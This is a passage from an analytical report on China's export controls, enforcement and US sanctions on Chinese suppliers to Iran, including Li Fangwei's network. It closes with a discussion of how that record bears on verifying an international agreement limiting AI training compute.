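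Some members of Congress doubted that China would keep its word, because it had helped Pakistan after 1985. Others wanted to wait another year, or until China behaved better on missiles and chemicals. Einhorn replied that if the United States changed its terms after China had met them, China would have little reason to bargain again. China could also buy reactors from France, Russia or Canada, which would ask for less. This was a reasonable defence of the deal, but it also shows that American leverage was limited and might not have lasted.

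### Comparing the fields

China acted first on chemicals, then on nuclear goods and last on missiles, as we would expect if what mattered most was how detailed the treaties were. But the timing of the nuclear and missile rules fits American pressure better.

| Field | What the treaty required | When the main export rules came | Best explanation | Hard to separate from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Detailed controls, declarations and inspections | 1995, 16 months before China completed ratification | Treaty detail | China's long-standing support for a ban; the prospect of inspections |
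| Nuclear | Safeguards on exports, but no specific domestic law | 1997, five years after joining the NPT | Treaty detail for the delay; the American bargain for the date | Lessons that Chinese officials drew from the ring magnets |
| Missile | No treaty | 2002 | American pressure | Changed Chinese views after September 2001 |

Medeiros found no American influence on China's decision to join the CWC or on its rules for carrying out the convention. That fits the treaty-detail argument, but China may have legislated promptly because it already wanted the ban. Japan had used chemical weapons against Chinese troops, and China had taken part in negotiating the convention since the early 1980s.

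The prospect of OPCW inspections may also have hurried officials more than the treaty's wording did, but there are too few treaties to separate the two effects. Neither explains why China added ten chemicals from the Australia Group's list to its export controls in 1998, which the CWC did not require. China agreed to do so at a summit with Clinton, and Medeiros counted it as a case of major American influence.

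The NPT's lack of detail helps explain why China joined in 1992 without writing nuclear export regulations, but not why it wrote them in 1997, since the treaty had not changed. China met the deadline in its bargain with Washington, but Chinese officials also told Medeiros that the ring magnet sale had shown them how inadequate their internal controls were. The sale also led to the American loan freeze, so it is impossible to tell how far officials were responding to the weaknesses it exposed and how far to the freeze. Medeiros rated American influence on the nuclear regulations as only supportive, because China may have been moving towards them anyway.

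China's decision to end nuclear cooperation with Iran is a much clearer example of American influence. No treaty required it, Chinese companies stood to lose business, and the United States had spent years asking for it. Without American pressure, China would very probably have gone ahead with at least some of the sales.

China's missile controls also owe a great deal to the United States, because few others inside or outside China were asking for them. But Washington first raised the subject in 1987 and China issued no regulation until 2002, so US pressure was clearly not enough by itself. China's aerospace industry was large, profitable to its managers and difficult to supervise. Chinese strategists did not see missiles as closely linked to weapons of mass destruction, and they resented US arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros wrote in 2005 that Chinese leaders had become more aware of the dangers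 of proliferation after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The 2002 regulation could therefore reflect a change in leaders' views, the approaching summit in Texas, or both.

China's long wait to regulate exports of biological goods fits the treaty-detail argument, since the BWC is loosely worded. But China issued the regulation in the same month as the Texas summit, so relations with Washington seem a likelier explanation for the date.

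### Chinese accounts

Chinese officials usually present the controls as China's own choice, in line with its interests and with what the 2003 white paper called an "international consensus". Medeiros reported that by 2005 there was little debate in Beijing about whether chemical and nuclear non-proliferation served China's security. However, Chinese officials had said for years that supplier groups such as the MTCR lacked the international mandate of a treaty open to all states. This suggests another reading of the treaty-detail argument: China may have moved faster under the CWC partly because officials considered its rules more legitimate.

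In private, some officials gave Washington a larger role, telling Medeiros that many of China's promises to the United States, above all on missiles, were political commitments that depended on good relations. Many also suspected that Washington was using non-proliferation to make China follow American policy in regions such as the Middle East. This weakens the socialisation argument, because officials who had been persuaded that missile exports harmed China would not have made restrictions depend on good relations with the United States. In 2005 the Arms Control Association similarly described most of China's past compliance as narrow, legalistic and tactical.

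In a 1999 essay that Medeiros discusses, Hu argued that civilian nuclear officials pressed for better controls because they wanted foreign reactors, and that Washington acted as an "inducer and enforcer". Medeiros objected that the same industry kept looking for business in Iran, Algeria and Pakistan. This is a fair objection to the idea that the industry had come to favor restraint, but it is compatible with Hu's account. An American offer of reactors could influence Beijing only if someone there wanted them, and the nuclear industry was the group most obviously likely to.

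### With less American leverage

China now designs and exports its own reactors, so the United States would get much less in return for access to American ones than it did in 1997. Yet China has expanded its export controls since 2020 without any known bargain with the United States, which suggests that American rewards were not the only thing behind them. By then China had its own reasons to want strong export powers, including its trade dispute with Washington, so the expansion is weak evidence that its leaders have become more committed to non-proliferation.

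The treaty's detailed requirements still seem to matter in the chemical field. China updated its chemical list in time for the 2020 additions to the CWC's schedules, even though the United States offered no reward for doing so. The administrative explanation is now somewhat weaker, because China has experienced licensing offices. But the long-outdated biological list shows that officials can still neglect a field in which no outside body checks their work.

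The later reactor sales to Pakistan are a harder test because China's promise to the Nuclear Suppliers Group on full-scope safeguards was not backed by a treaty and conflicted with its close partnership with Pakistan. The United States also had little to offer or withhold that would have changed China's decision.

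## Enforcement and US sanctions on Chinese firms

The United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese companies for helping foreign weapons programmes. China discloses much less about the companies it punishes. The Arms Control Association noted in 2005 that China published no figures on licence refusals or on how many violators it prosecuted each year. Anyone judging Chinese enforcement therefore has to rely heavily on foreign accusations, which vary in quality.

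### Three ways a sensitive export can leave China

Suppose investigators find Chinese graphite in an Iranian missile. It could have left China in any of these ways:

- *The state approved the sale.* Officials licensed it, or knew about it and let it go ahead. If China had promised not to allow such sales, this would be strong evidence of bad faith.
- *The state failed to stop it.* The exporter needed a licence and shipped without one. This happens in every large trading country, so a single case reveals little about the government's intentions. What officials did once they found out is better evidence.
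- *No rule covered it.* The graphite was on no control list, and the seller had no reason to suspect the buyer. This counts against China's good faith only if officials knew about the gap and left it open.

Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation is right. In 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, told the US Senate that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own but that the government condoned some of their activities (Kan 2015, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, Congressional Research Service). He did not say how often each happened.

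An enforcement failure can also become something closer to approval. If other governments keep naming the same exporter and he stays in business for ten years, it is hard to believe that officials missed him.

### China's own investigations

Medeiros concluded in 2005 that enforcement was by far the weakest part of China's export control system. Chinese officials seemed to learn of most illegal shipments from foreign intelligence, mainly American and British. Medeiros thought they had probably also opened cases on their own information, but could not confirm it.

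In the best-known success, China intercepted a 2003 shipment to North Korea of tributyl phosphate, a solvent that can separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. China then set up a rapid-response group of officials from the commerce and foreign ministries, the defence industry regulator, customs and the police, because a tip about a ship may leave little time to act. The case suggests China was willing to stop a sale to a close partner when it had good information.

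On 25 May 2004, the Ministry of Commerce published its first penalties, which were fines on a trading company in Jiangsu and a chemical producer in Shandong for exporting goods covered by the missile regulations without permission. Medeiros gives the fines as "millions of renminbi (thousands of U.S. dollars)", which cannot be right, since a million renminbi was then worth about $120,000. The Arms Control Association wrote the next year that no specific information about the violations or penalties was available. By April 2005, two other cases were under criminal investigation, but neither had reached prosecutors.

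Medeiros found that investigators had little experience and too readily accepted companies' explanations of who their customers were. The Ministry of Commerce also had no computerised record of past licences, and the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, had no X-ray machines for vehicles.

Some large state companies, such as the arms manufacturer NORINCO, could have the same rank as a ministry, which made it hard for commerce officials to demand their export records. The United States sometimes criticised these companies publicly to get China's leaders to investigate them.

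Medeiros could not tell whether enforcement was weak because China lacked political will, resources, or both. More staff and better equipment would have helped at Dandong, but only the leadership could have given a commerce official the authority to question NORINCO.

Both studies date from 2005, so they do not cover China's use of the heavier penalties in its 2020 Export Control Law. Under Article 34 of that law, a company that exports controlled goods without a licence can be fined five to ten times its turnover from the sale. An illegal sale worth 1 million yuan ($150,000) could bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan. The 2002 missile regulations allowed much smaller fines.

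Some signs of change appeared after 2005. Kan reports that by 2006 state companies under US sanctions had begun to seek American training in export controls. NORINCO set up an internal compliance programme, and in 2008 its president signed a statement on non-proliferation. Yet in July 2011 NORINCO and two other state companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite a UN embargo. The arms were conventional, but a company that took its compliance programme seriously would still have refused the sale.

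In September 2016, Chinese police also announced an investigation of the Hongxiang group, a large private trader in Dandong, for serious economic crimes. As in 2003, China acted after a foreign government had brought it a case. American prosecutors had travelled to Beijing to present their allegations, and in September they charged one of the group's companies with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank.

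### How US sanctions work

Several laws and presidential orders allow the United States to cut the owner of a Chinese factory off from American goods, customers and banks, although it cannot close the factory itself.

| Law or order | What US officials must find | Main effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Missile provisions of the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Administration Act | It knowingly transferred goods on the MTCR's list | No US missile-related exports or contracts, usually for two years; in serious cases, no sales to the United States |
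| Chemical and biological provisions of the same acts | It knowingly helped a chemical or biological weapons programme | No sales to the US government or the US market |
| Iran Nonproliferation Act (2000), later extended to Syria and North Korea | Credible information that it supplied listed goods, or unlisted ones that could contribute materially to such weapons | No US arms, dual-use goods or government contracts, usually for two years |
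| Executive Order 12938 | It contributed materially to proliferation | No sales to the US government or the US market |
| Executive Order 13382 | It took part in proliferation, or supported someone listed for it | Assets in the United States frozen; Americans may not deal with it |

None of these measures requires a trial. "Credible information" is a far lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. Officials can also rely on secret intelligence. In three cases from 2003 and 2004, the United States did not name the country that had received the missile technology.

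Executive Order 13382 most harms companies that trade internationally. The Treasury puts companies sanctioned under it on its list of "specially designated nationals", which shuts them out of the American financial system. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so a listed company struggles to use dollars anywhere. The Commerce Department has a separate Entity List of foreign companies that generally need a licence to receive American goods.

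A law can also require harsher sanctions than a president wants. When the United States sanctioned NORINCO over missile technology in September 2003, the Helms Amendment required the import ban to cover much of China's electronics and aerospace trade. By one estimate, this would have affected $12 billion of imports a year. The Bush administration waived the wider ban, kept renewing the waiver, and made it permanent in 2007. According to Kan, the administration did not cite any new Chinese cooperation in return.

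### What a count of sanctions measures

Kan's report lists every sanction the United States imposed on Chinese entities over weapons proliferation from 1991 to 2014. The table below counts the entries by date and legal basis. Its total for 2009–2014 matches Kan's count of 18 occasions.

| Period | Sanctions | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | 3 | Two for missile technology sent to Pakistan, including the M-11 case; one for chemical weapons materials sent to Iran |
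| 2001–2008 | 20 | 12 under the Iran Nonproliferation Act or its successor |
| 2009–2014 | 18 | 11 named one businessman, Li Fangwei, or his companies |

Much of the increase in these figures after 2000 reflects a new law and a president more willing to impose sanctions, so it does not necessarily mean that Chinese proliferation surged. Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act in 2000, and the Bush administration used it often. The Clinton administration had waived missile sanctions that same year in return for a Chinese pledge. US intelligence called China "the most significant supplier" of weapons-related goods to foreign countries in the second half of 1996, yet none of the listed sanctions were imposed that year.

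The entries also differ greatly in seriousness. Of the seven from 2009–2014 that did not name Li, three concerned North Korean officials and bankers working in China, and two concerned petrol sales to Iran and dealings with its banks. One covered 20 companies in Hong Kong, and the other was for exporting paint to Pakistan's Chashma nuclear power plant.

American priorities still affect the number of sanctions. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by a body that advises Congress, lists seven dates between then and the end of August on which Washington sanctioned Chinese or Hong Kong targets over Iran. On four of those dates, the sanctions concerned only oil or finance. Those sanctions were part of an effort to isolate Iran economically and are not evidence that Chinese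 companies were sending it more missile parts.

A fall in the number of sanctions would be just as ambiguous. Chinese companies might have stopped selling or become better at hiding their sales, or a US president might have held back sanctions to avoid a dispute before a summit. It is more useful to look at what a company sold, whether it kept selling after other governments had named it, and how Chinese officials responded.

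### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, ran a group of companies in and around the north-eastern port of Dalian. The best known was LIMMT, a metals trader. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes Li as a major supplier to Iran's missile programme from 2006 until at least 2014. The goods included gyroscopes and accelerometers, which help guide missiles, as well as graphite cylinders, very strong steel and high-grade aluminium alloy.

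The United States first sanctioned LIMMT in September 2004. According to The Daily Beast's *Tehran’s Chinese Missile Man*, American officials in Beijing first urged China to act against Li in about 2006. In June 2006 the Treasury put LIMMT on its list of specially designated nationals. It added Li in April 2009, and the same day prosecutors in New York charged him with 118 counts of misusing the city's banks. By the end of 2014 the United States had sanctioned Li or his companies 14 times.

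The listings forced Li to work in secret but did not stop him. The US Justice Department alleged that he set up a network of front companies, many of them at LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. He allegedly used them to make more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth over $8.5 million in total, between 2006 and 2014, including some sales to American companies.

In April 2014 the department unsealed a federal indictment charging Li with seven offences, including sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud. Prosecutors also seized about $6.9 million. They could not reach the front companies' money in Chinese banks, but those banks had dollar accounts at banks in the United States, and American law let prosecutors take an equivalent sum from these accounts after showing probable cause. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest or conviction.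 No court has tried the charges.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, said China "resolutely opposes" unilateral sanctions on its companies and citizens under American law. He warned that such sanctions would harm cooperation on non-proliferation, but also said China would "seriously deal" with violations of its export controls (Reuters 2014). Washington did not press China very hard in public. The day after the charges were announced, the State Department said the two countries agreed about non-proliferation.

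China had not arrested Li by then, even though foreign reporters had contacted him. *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018), a study from King's College London, used Chinese court records, company registers and trade data to show that Li was still active. It also found that his family and associates were still running companies that exported dual-use goods to Iran.

Li may have gone to prison in 2019. A German documentary released in 2023 includes interviews with his older brother, who could not reach him, and a neighbour, who said the authorities had jailed him. American officials also stopped talking about Li around 2019. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* describes the imprisonment as probably part of a secret deal between the two countries. The evidence is circumstantial and does not establish what crime, if any, a Chinese court convicted him of.

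Exports from the network apparently continued without him. In May 2023 the United States unsealed charges against Qiao Xiangjiang, allegedly an employee of Sinotech Dalian, one of Li's companies. Prosecutors accused Qiao of helping to supply Iran from 2019 to 2022 with isostatic graphite, a dense material used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missiles. The film-makers had found Sinotech's factory deserted in August 2021, but Krzyzaniak cites a satellite image from that October showing a truck at its warehouse, and company records showing that the firm still had staff in 2023. Li's younger brother owned 76% of the firm.

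A gap in the rules cannot explain Li's career, because many of the goods he allegedly sold were on international control lists and China had required licences for missile-related goods since 2002. China may have failed to notice him in 2004, but that explanation was no longer credible by 2009, when his name, his main company and the charges against him were public. The police may have lacked evidence that would satisfy a Chinese court, or local officials in Dalian may have protected him, but China published neither the result of an investigation nor a reason for not holding one. Most likely, the authorities tolerated Li for years, though this does not show that they approved his sales.

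If China did eventually jail him, it gave up much of the benefit, warning other exporters and answering American criticism, by not publicizing the conviction.

### Missile propellant for Iran

Solid-fuel missiles burn a mixture of fuel and an oxidiser, usually ammonium perchlorate. Iran can make ammonium perchlorate from sodium perchlorate, an industrial chemical that Chinese factories produce in bulk.

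In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned suppliers of Chinese propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and in November it sanctioned a network that it said had bought hundreds of tonnes of such ingredients since 2023 (Croucher, 2026, *How Iran can still build missiles*).

Croucher describes how buyers hide these purchases. An Iranian missile organisation uses a procurement company, which works through a front company in a place such as Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. A freight company may then relabel the goods or name a false end user, while the payment goes through a bank in another country. Some manufacturers know where their goods are going, but brokers deceive others, so a Chinese factory might believe it was selling to a customer in Dubai.

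That explanation does not fit the shipments of March 2026. A week after the war began, two cargo ships from Iran's state shipping line left a chemical terminal in Zhuhai, in southern China, for Iran. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, The Washington Post concluded from shipping data, satellite images and expert analysis that the ships were probably carrying sodium perchlorate. Nobody outside China is known to have inspected the cargo. In April, American forces seized another ship bound for Iran, the Touska. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it had docked at a Chinese port known for loading chemicals, though this does not prove what it was carrying.

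If the Post was right, Chinese customs officers could have spotted a possible problem in March without foreign intelligence, because they could see an Iranian state ship, its declared destination and a large chemical cargo. Officials either decided that the cargo needed no licence, licensed it, or did not look closely.

The Chinese authorities may have had a legal reason not to require a licence, because sodium perchlorate is not on the MTCR's list, although ammonium perchlorate is. But China's catch-all clause can apply to unlisted goods too, and after the sanctions of April 2025 anyone selling large amounts of the chemical to Iran had good reason to ask what it was for. China could also have closed the gap in the list by putting the chemical under temporary control.

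In May 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Hitex Insulation, for supplying carbon fibre and other aerospace materials to the missile and space force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 29 September the United States sanctioned another 13 people and organisations, some of them in China and Hong Kong, over Iranian arms purchases, according to *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026).

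One of the ten targets the US Treasury sanctioned over Iran's weapons procurement was Seyyed Asghar Alizadeh Tabatabai, who represented Iran's defence ministry in Beijing. The Treasury said he coordinated purchases of finished weapons and dual-use parts in China, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Medeiros reported in 2005 that China's Ministry of State Security was learning to monitor foreigners who came to buy controlled goods, and a defence ministry's agent in Beijing would be an obvious person to watch.

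In April 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that China was arming Iran, saying that China strictly controlled exports of military products and that reports of Chinese military support were "purely fabricated". That statement does not cover sodium perchlorate or carbon fibre, which are industrial goods that can also be used to make missiles.

### China's objection to unilateral sanctions

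China's main argument is that the United States has no right to punish Chinese companies under American law. In August 2026 the Foreign Ministry again rejected what it calls illegal unilateral sanctions with no basis in international law and no authorisation from the UN Security Council. China also objects that many of the goods are on no control list and that Washington does not share its evidence.

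China accepts UN sanctions in principle. Its Foreign Relations Law requires the state to carry out binding Security Council sanctions, as Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* explains. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on what the UN had banned at the time of each sale.

| Alleged sales to Iran | UN rules at the time | Were the goods on the MTCR's list? | Does the objection hold? |
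|---|---|---|---|
| Li's missile parts, 2006–2014 | Ban on listed missile goods from December 2006, with China's vote | Many of them | Mostly not |
| Sinotech's graphite, 2019–2022 | Listed missile goods needed the Security Council's approval | The higher grades | Not if it was a listed grade |
| Propellant ingredients, late 2023 to September 2025 | No ban on missile goods in force | Not sodium perchlorate | Yes |
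| Suspected sodium perchlorate, March 2026 | Disputed | No | Depends on the dispute |

The case against Li Fangwei is the most damaging for China. Iran Watch's *Verified Complaint and Superseding Indictment Against Li Fangwei* (2014) alleges that he sold Iran metal goods that the UN had banned because they were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. If he did, China had its own duty to stop him, whatever it thought of American law.

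The latest cases depend on whether the earlier UN sanctions on Iran are back in force. France, Germany and the United Kingdom say they restored them in September 2025 through "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. China rejects this and says the resolution's provisions expired that October. In China's view, no UN rule covered the ships that left Zhuhai.

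Even where the objection to US sanctions is right, it concerns only whether the United States may punish a Chinese company, not whether the company broke Chinese law. China's catch-all clause does not depend on a UN ban or an international list, so Chinese officials could reject the sanctions and still investigate the exporter.

The complaint about evidence has some merit. Many US announcements give little more than a name and a short accusation, and American intelligence has been wrong. In 1993 the United States insisted on an inspection of a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, which it suspected of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the episode still affects how China responds to such claims. But the complaint does not apply to Li's case, which American diplomats had raised for years and in which prosecutors published detailed charges. It is also hard to reconcile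 with the 2003 interception, when China acted on information from foreign governments.

China has also adopted unilateral measures. Since 2020 its Ministry of Commerce has been able to list foreign companies that it thinks endanger China's sovereignty, security or development, according to WilmerHale's *China, the United States, and the Rivalry Over the Imposition of Unilateral* (2024). On 2 May 2026 the ministry forbade people and companies in China to comply with certain US sanctions, the first time it had used this power. The order protected five companies that the United States had sanctioned for buying or processing Iranian oil, but none of the companies accused of supplying Iran's missile programme.

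## What the record implies for an AI agreement

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model a country may build. Researchers have drafted or outlined several such treaties, most of which would require governments to control the companies that train the largest models and to let outsiders check compliance. China's record with weapons treaties offers some evidence of how it would handle both.

The argument from precedent runs as follows:

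1. When a treaty spells out what a government must do at home, China writes detailed rules.
2. Chinese ministries can run control lists, licences and company reports.
3. China has admitted international inspectors to its civilian chemical industry more than 500 times.
4. China could therefore carry out a detailed AI agreement at home.

The conclusion is only about China's ability to carry out an agreement. China might still refuse to sign one, or sign it and cheat. The argument also assumes that AI is similar enough to chemicals for the same tools to work.

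### Would China write detailed rules?

The evidence that China would write domestic rules for an AI agreement comes mostly from Decree 190, which it issued before ratifying the detailed Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). China was much slower to write rules under the vaguer Biological Weapons Convention.

However, the CWC required China to give up very little. China declared no stockpile, and its companies could go on making nearly everything they sold. AI matters far more to China's leaders. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that China has backed away from stricter AI safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop is the greatest threat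 to security. They think American lawmakers have done much the same.

Nuclear testing is a closer precedent because it was central to China's military power. China announced a moratorium in 1996, which shows that it can accept a limit on something it values. However, it was much slower to accept outside checks through the monitoring stations.

China may also have acted promptly on the CWC because it already wanted the treaty, and it might do the same with an AI agreement it had helped to write. If it signed an AI agreement mainly under foreign pressure, it would more likely be slow, as it was in making its missile pledges binding on companies.

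American rewards helped bring about China's missile and nuclear rules, and the United States could also reward an AI agreement by easing its restrictions on exports of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. Such an offer to China would resemble the 1997 bargain over reactors, and would likewise lose its value once China could make comparable chips itself.

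### Could Chinese ministries run the system?

China already has offices suited to carrying out an AI agreement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs the chemical controls, also has a role in AI policy. In August 2026 one of its vice-ministers described efforts to set up AI ethics reviews in several cities, and the ministry said China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). But MIIT also has to develop the industries it regulates, and refusing a permit to a leading company is much harder than writing a standard.

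China's enforcement record is a more serious problem. China let Li Fangwei's companies supply Iran's missile programme for years after other governments had named him. Under an AI agreement, officials would have fewer companies to watch, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas the chemical industry has more than a thousand declared sites and many small traders. That would help officials find violations, but it would not make them more willing to punish a politically connected company, and such unwillingness seems to have been part of the difficulty with state arms exporters such as NORINCO.

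Domestic rules on companies may also fail to restrain the state. Decree 190 may not cover military laboratories, and a similar decree for AI could leave the same gap by requiring private developers, but not military institutes, to get permits for training models. An international agreement would still bind the whole government, as the CWC does. Other countries would have to check the military's conduct themselves, because a Chinese permit system would give them little information about it.

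### Would inspections work as well for AI?

Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably need much more access than OPCW inspectors, whose routine visits to industrial plants last a few days at most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips, at least until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. China, which already wants fewer visits to some of its chemical plants, might well resist such access.

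Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and checking that there are no secret ones. The hundreds of OPCW inspections in China are evidence only about declared sites.

Secret data centres could be quite hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures the size of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It finds that satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 of them, which draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner tries to hide it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection. A treaty could allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites, as the CWC does, but another government would first need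 to know where to look.

Another difference is that a chemical stays in one place until somebody moves it, while anyone with access to a trained AI model can copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and leave the original intact. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and inspectors cannot recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that these developers defend publishing partly on the grounds that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models.

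Many proposals therefore try to control the training of new models, which needs chips, electricity and cooling in a physical building. In this respect a data centre is reasonably comparable to a chemical plant, though the comparison works much less well for the models trained there.

### Redrafting the 1995 chemical rules for AI

Developers often measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP). The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site.

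The table rewrites the State Council's Decree 190 along these lines. The redraft is a thought experiment, not a published proposal. Its thresholds and chip limit come from Scher and colleagues, but it allows narrow exceptions for the largest runs, following Article 6 of the decree.

| Decree 190 | Version for AI training | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|
| *List* (Article 3): categories of chemicals, proposed by the ministry and approved by the State Council | Category 1: runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Category 2: runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Partly. A threshold goes out of date |
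| *Designated site* (Article 6): Category 1 only in small facilities chosen by the ministry, for four purposes | Category 1 runs only in data centres chosen by the ministry, for purposes such as safety research | Yes, for declared chips |
| *Permit* (Article 7): no production without one | No Category 2 run without one | Yes, but reviews must be much faster |
| *Construction* (Article 8): approval before building and before starting production | The same for any site with more than 16 H100s | Yes |
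| *Storage* (Articles 9 and 10): special warehouse, records of what goes in and out, immediate report of any loss | Secure servers for weights, records of access, immediate report of any theft | Poorly. A copied model is not missing |
| *Disposal* (Article 11): province approves the method | Province approves the disposal of old chips and weights | For chips. Nobody can prove that no copy of a model remains |
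| *Export* (Articles 14 to 18): designated exporter and a foreign government's guarantee | The same for chips and weights | For chips. Not for models published online |
| *Reports* (Articles 5 and 20): amounts consumed and produced | Chip-hours used and models trained | Yes, if inspectors can check the figures |
| *Inspection* (Article 5, and the CWC): officials and OPCW teams visit plants | Officials and foreign inspectors visit data centres | For declared sites |
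| *Penalty* (Article 21): up to 200,000 yuan for illegal production | The same for an illegal run | No. The fine is far too small |

Suppose a company wants to train a model using 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which falls in Category 2. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, the run takes about two weeks. If the same review periods applied as under MIIT's current rules for chemical plants, the province and the ministry would have 40 working days to review the permit, so the review could take about four times as long as the training.

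International checks would also lag behind training. The OPCW gives Schedule 3 plants five days' notice of an inspection, and with the same notice, a third of this run would be over before inspectors arrived. If China declared past runs at the end of March of the next year, as it does for chemicals, other countries might not hear of a model trained in January until 14 months later. An AI agreement would need notice before each run and continuous records from the chips.

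The reports on consumption and output transfer better to AI. AI inspectors could compare the computing time available at a site with the runs its owner declared, much as chemical officials compare precursors with products. They could also repeat part of a run to see whether it gives the same result. Baker and colleagues discuss both methods but say important technical problems remain.

The decree's penalties would hardly deter an AI company. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, so a single chip costs more than the decree's maximum fine for illegal production. The company could also finish the model before the deadline to correct the violation and pay nothing. Cutting the power to a data centre, the AI equivalent of an order to halt production, would deter it.

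#### Why the threshold would have to fall

A compute threshold goes out of date faster than a list of nerve-agent precursors. A precursor stays dangerous in the same way for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations.

Suppose these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold every 18 months. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in three years, and a company could then train it with barely any monitoring, even outside a monitored site. On the same assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations but 18 days to perform 10²².

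Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but the agreement would then cover more and more companies, universities and small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as this happens, finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Decree 190 has no comparable restriction, and one would be much harder to enforce than a factory permit.

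Researchers also disagree about where a ban should start. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four drafts whose bans begin at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model. Their own draft would have prohibited that model, while the other three would have allowed it.

A separate list like the one under Decree 190 would be easy to update, but China's long-outdated biological export list shows that officials can neglect such a list for years. An AI agreement would therefore need a fixed date for a review of the threshold, preferably by an international body.

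### What researchers take from the OPCW and the IAEA

Researchers who look to the OPCW are mainly interested in how it handles goods with both civilian and weapons uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) compares AI chips to chemical precursors, which also have ordinary uses, so a treaty can control the supply of both and inspect the places that use them without banning either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the CWC's schedules show how to apply stricter rules to riskier items, but warns that every such analogy has significant limits.

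Chips should be easier to control than chemicals in one way, because advanced chips depend on a few companies, while thousands of factories can make industrial chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could follow new chips from these suppliers to the data centres that buy them. Chips sold before an agreement took effect would be harder to trace.

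The IAEA is a model for combining different kinds of evidence, since it checks nuclear material against the owner's records and also uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the agency works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce its findings alone, and predicts that an AI agency would face the same constraint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that agreements are hard to enforce when relations between major powers are bad, and that AI develops much faster than diplomacy.

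History also suggests that inspections under an AI agreement could take a long time to arrange. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), countries took 13 years after the IAEA's founding to agree on its model inspection agreement. Soviet objections kept on-site inspections out of the arms control agreements of the early 1970s, which relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

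Some verification methods could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for technical tools that do not yet exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It also describes a less intrusive method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers, and suggests trying such methods on chip exports before relying on them in a treaty.

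Other tools would check a declared site without placing inspectors next to every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. It does not address undeclared computing, including hidden sites.

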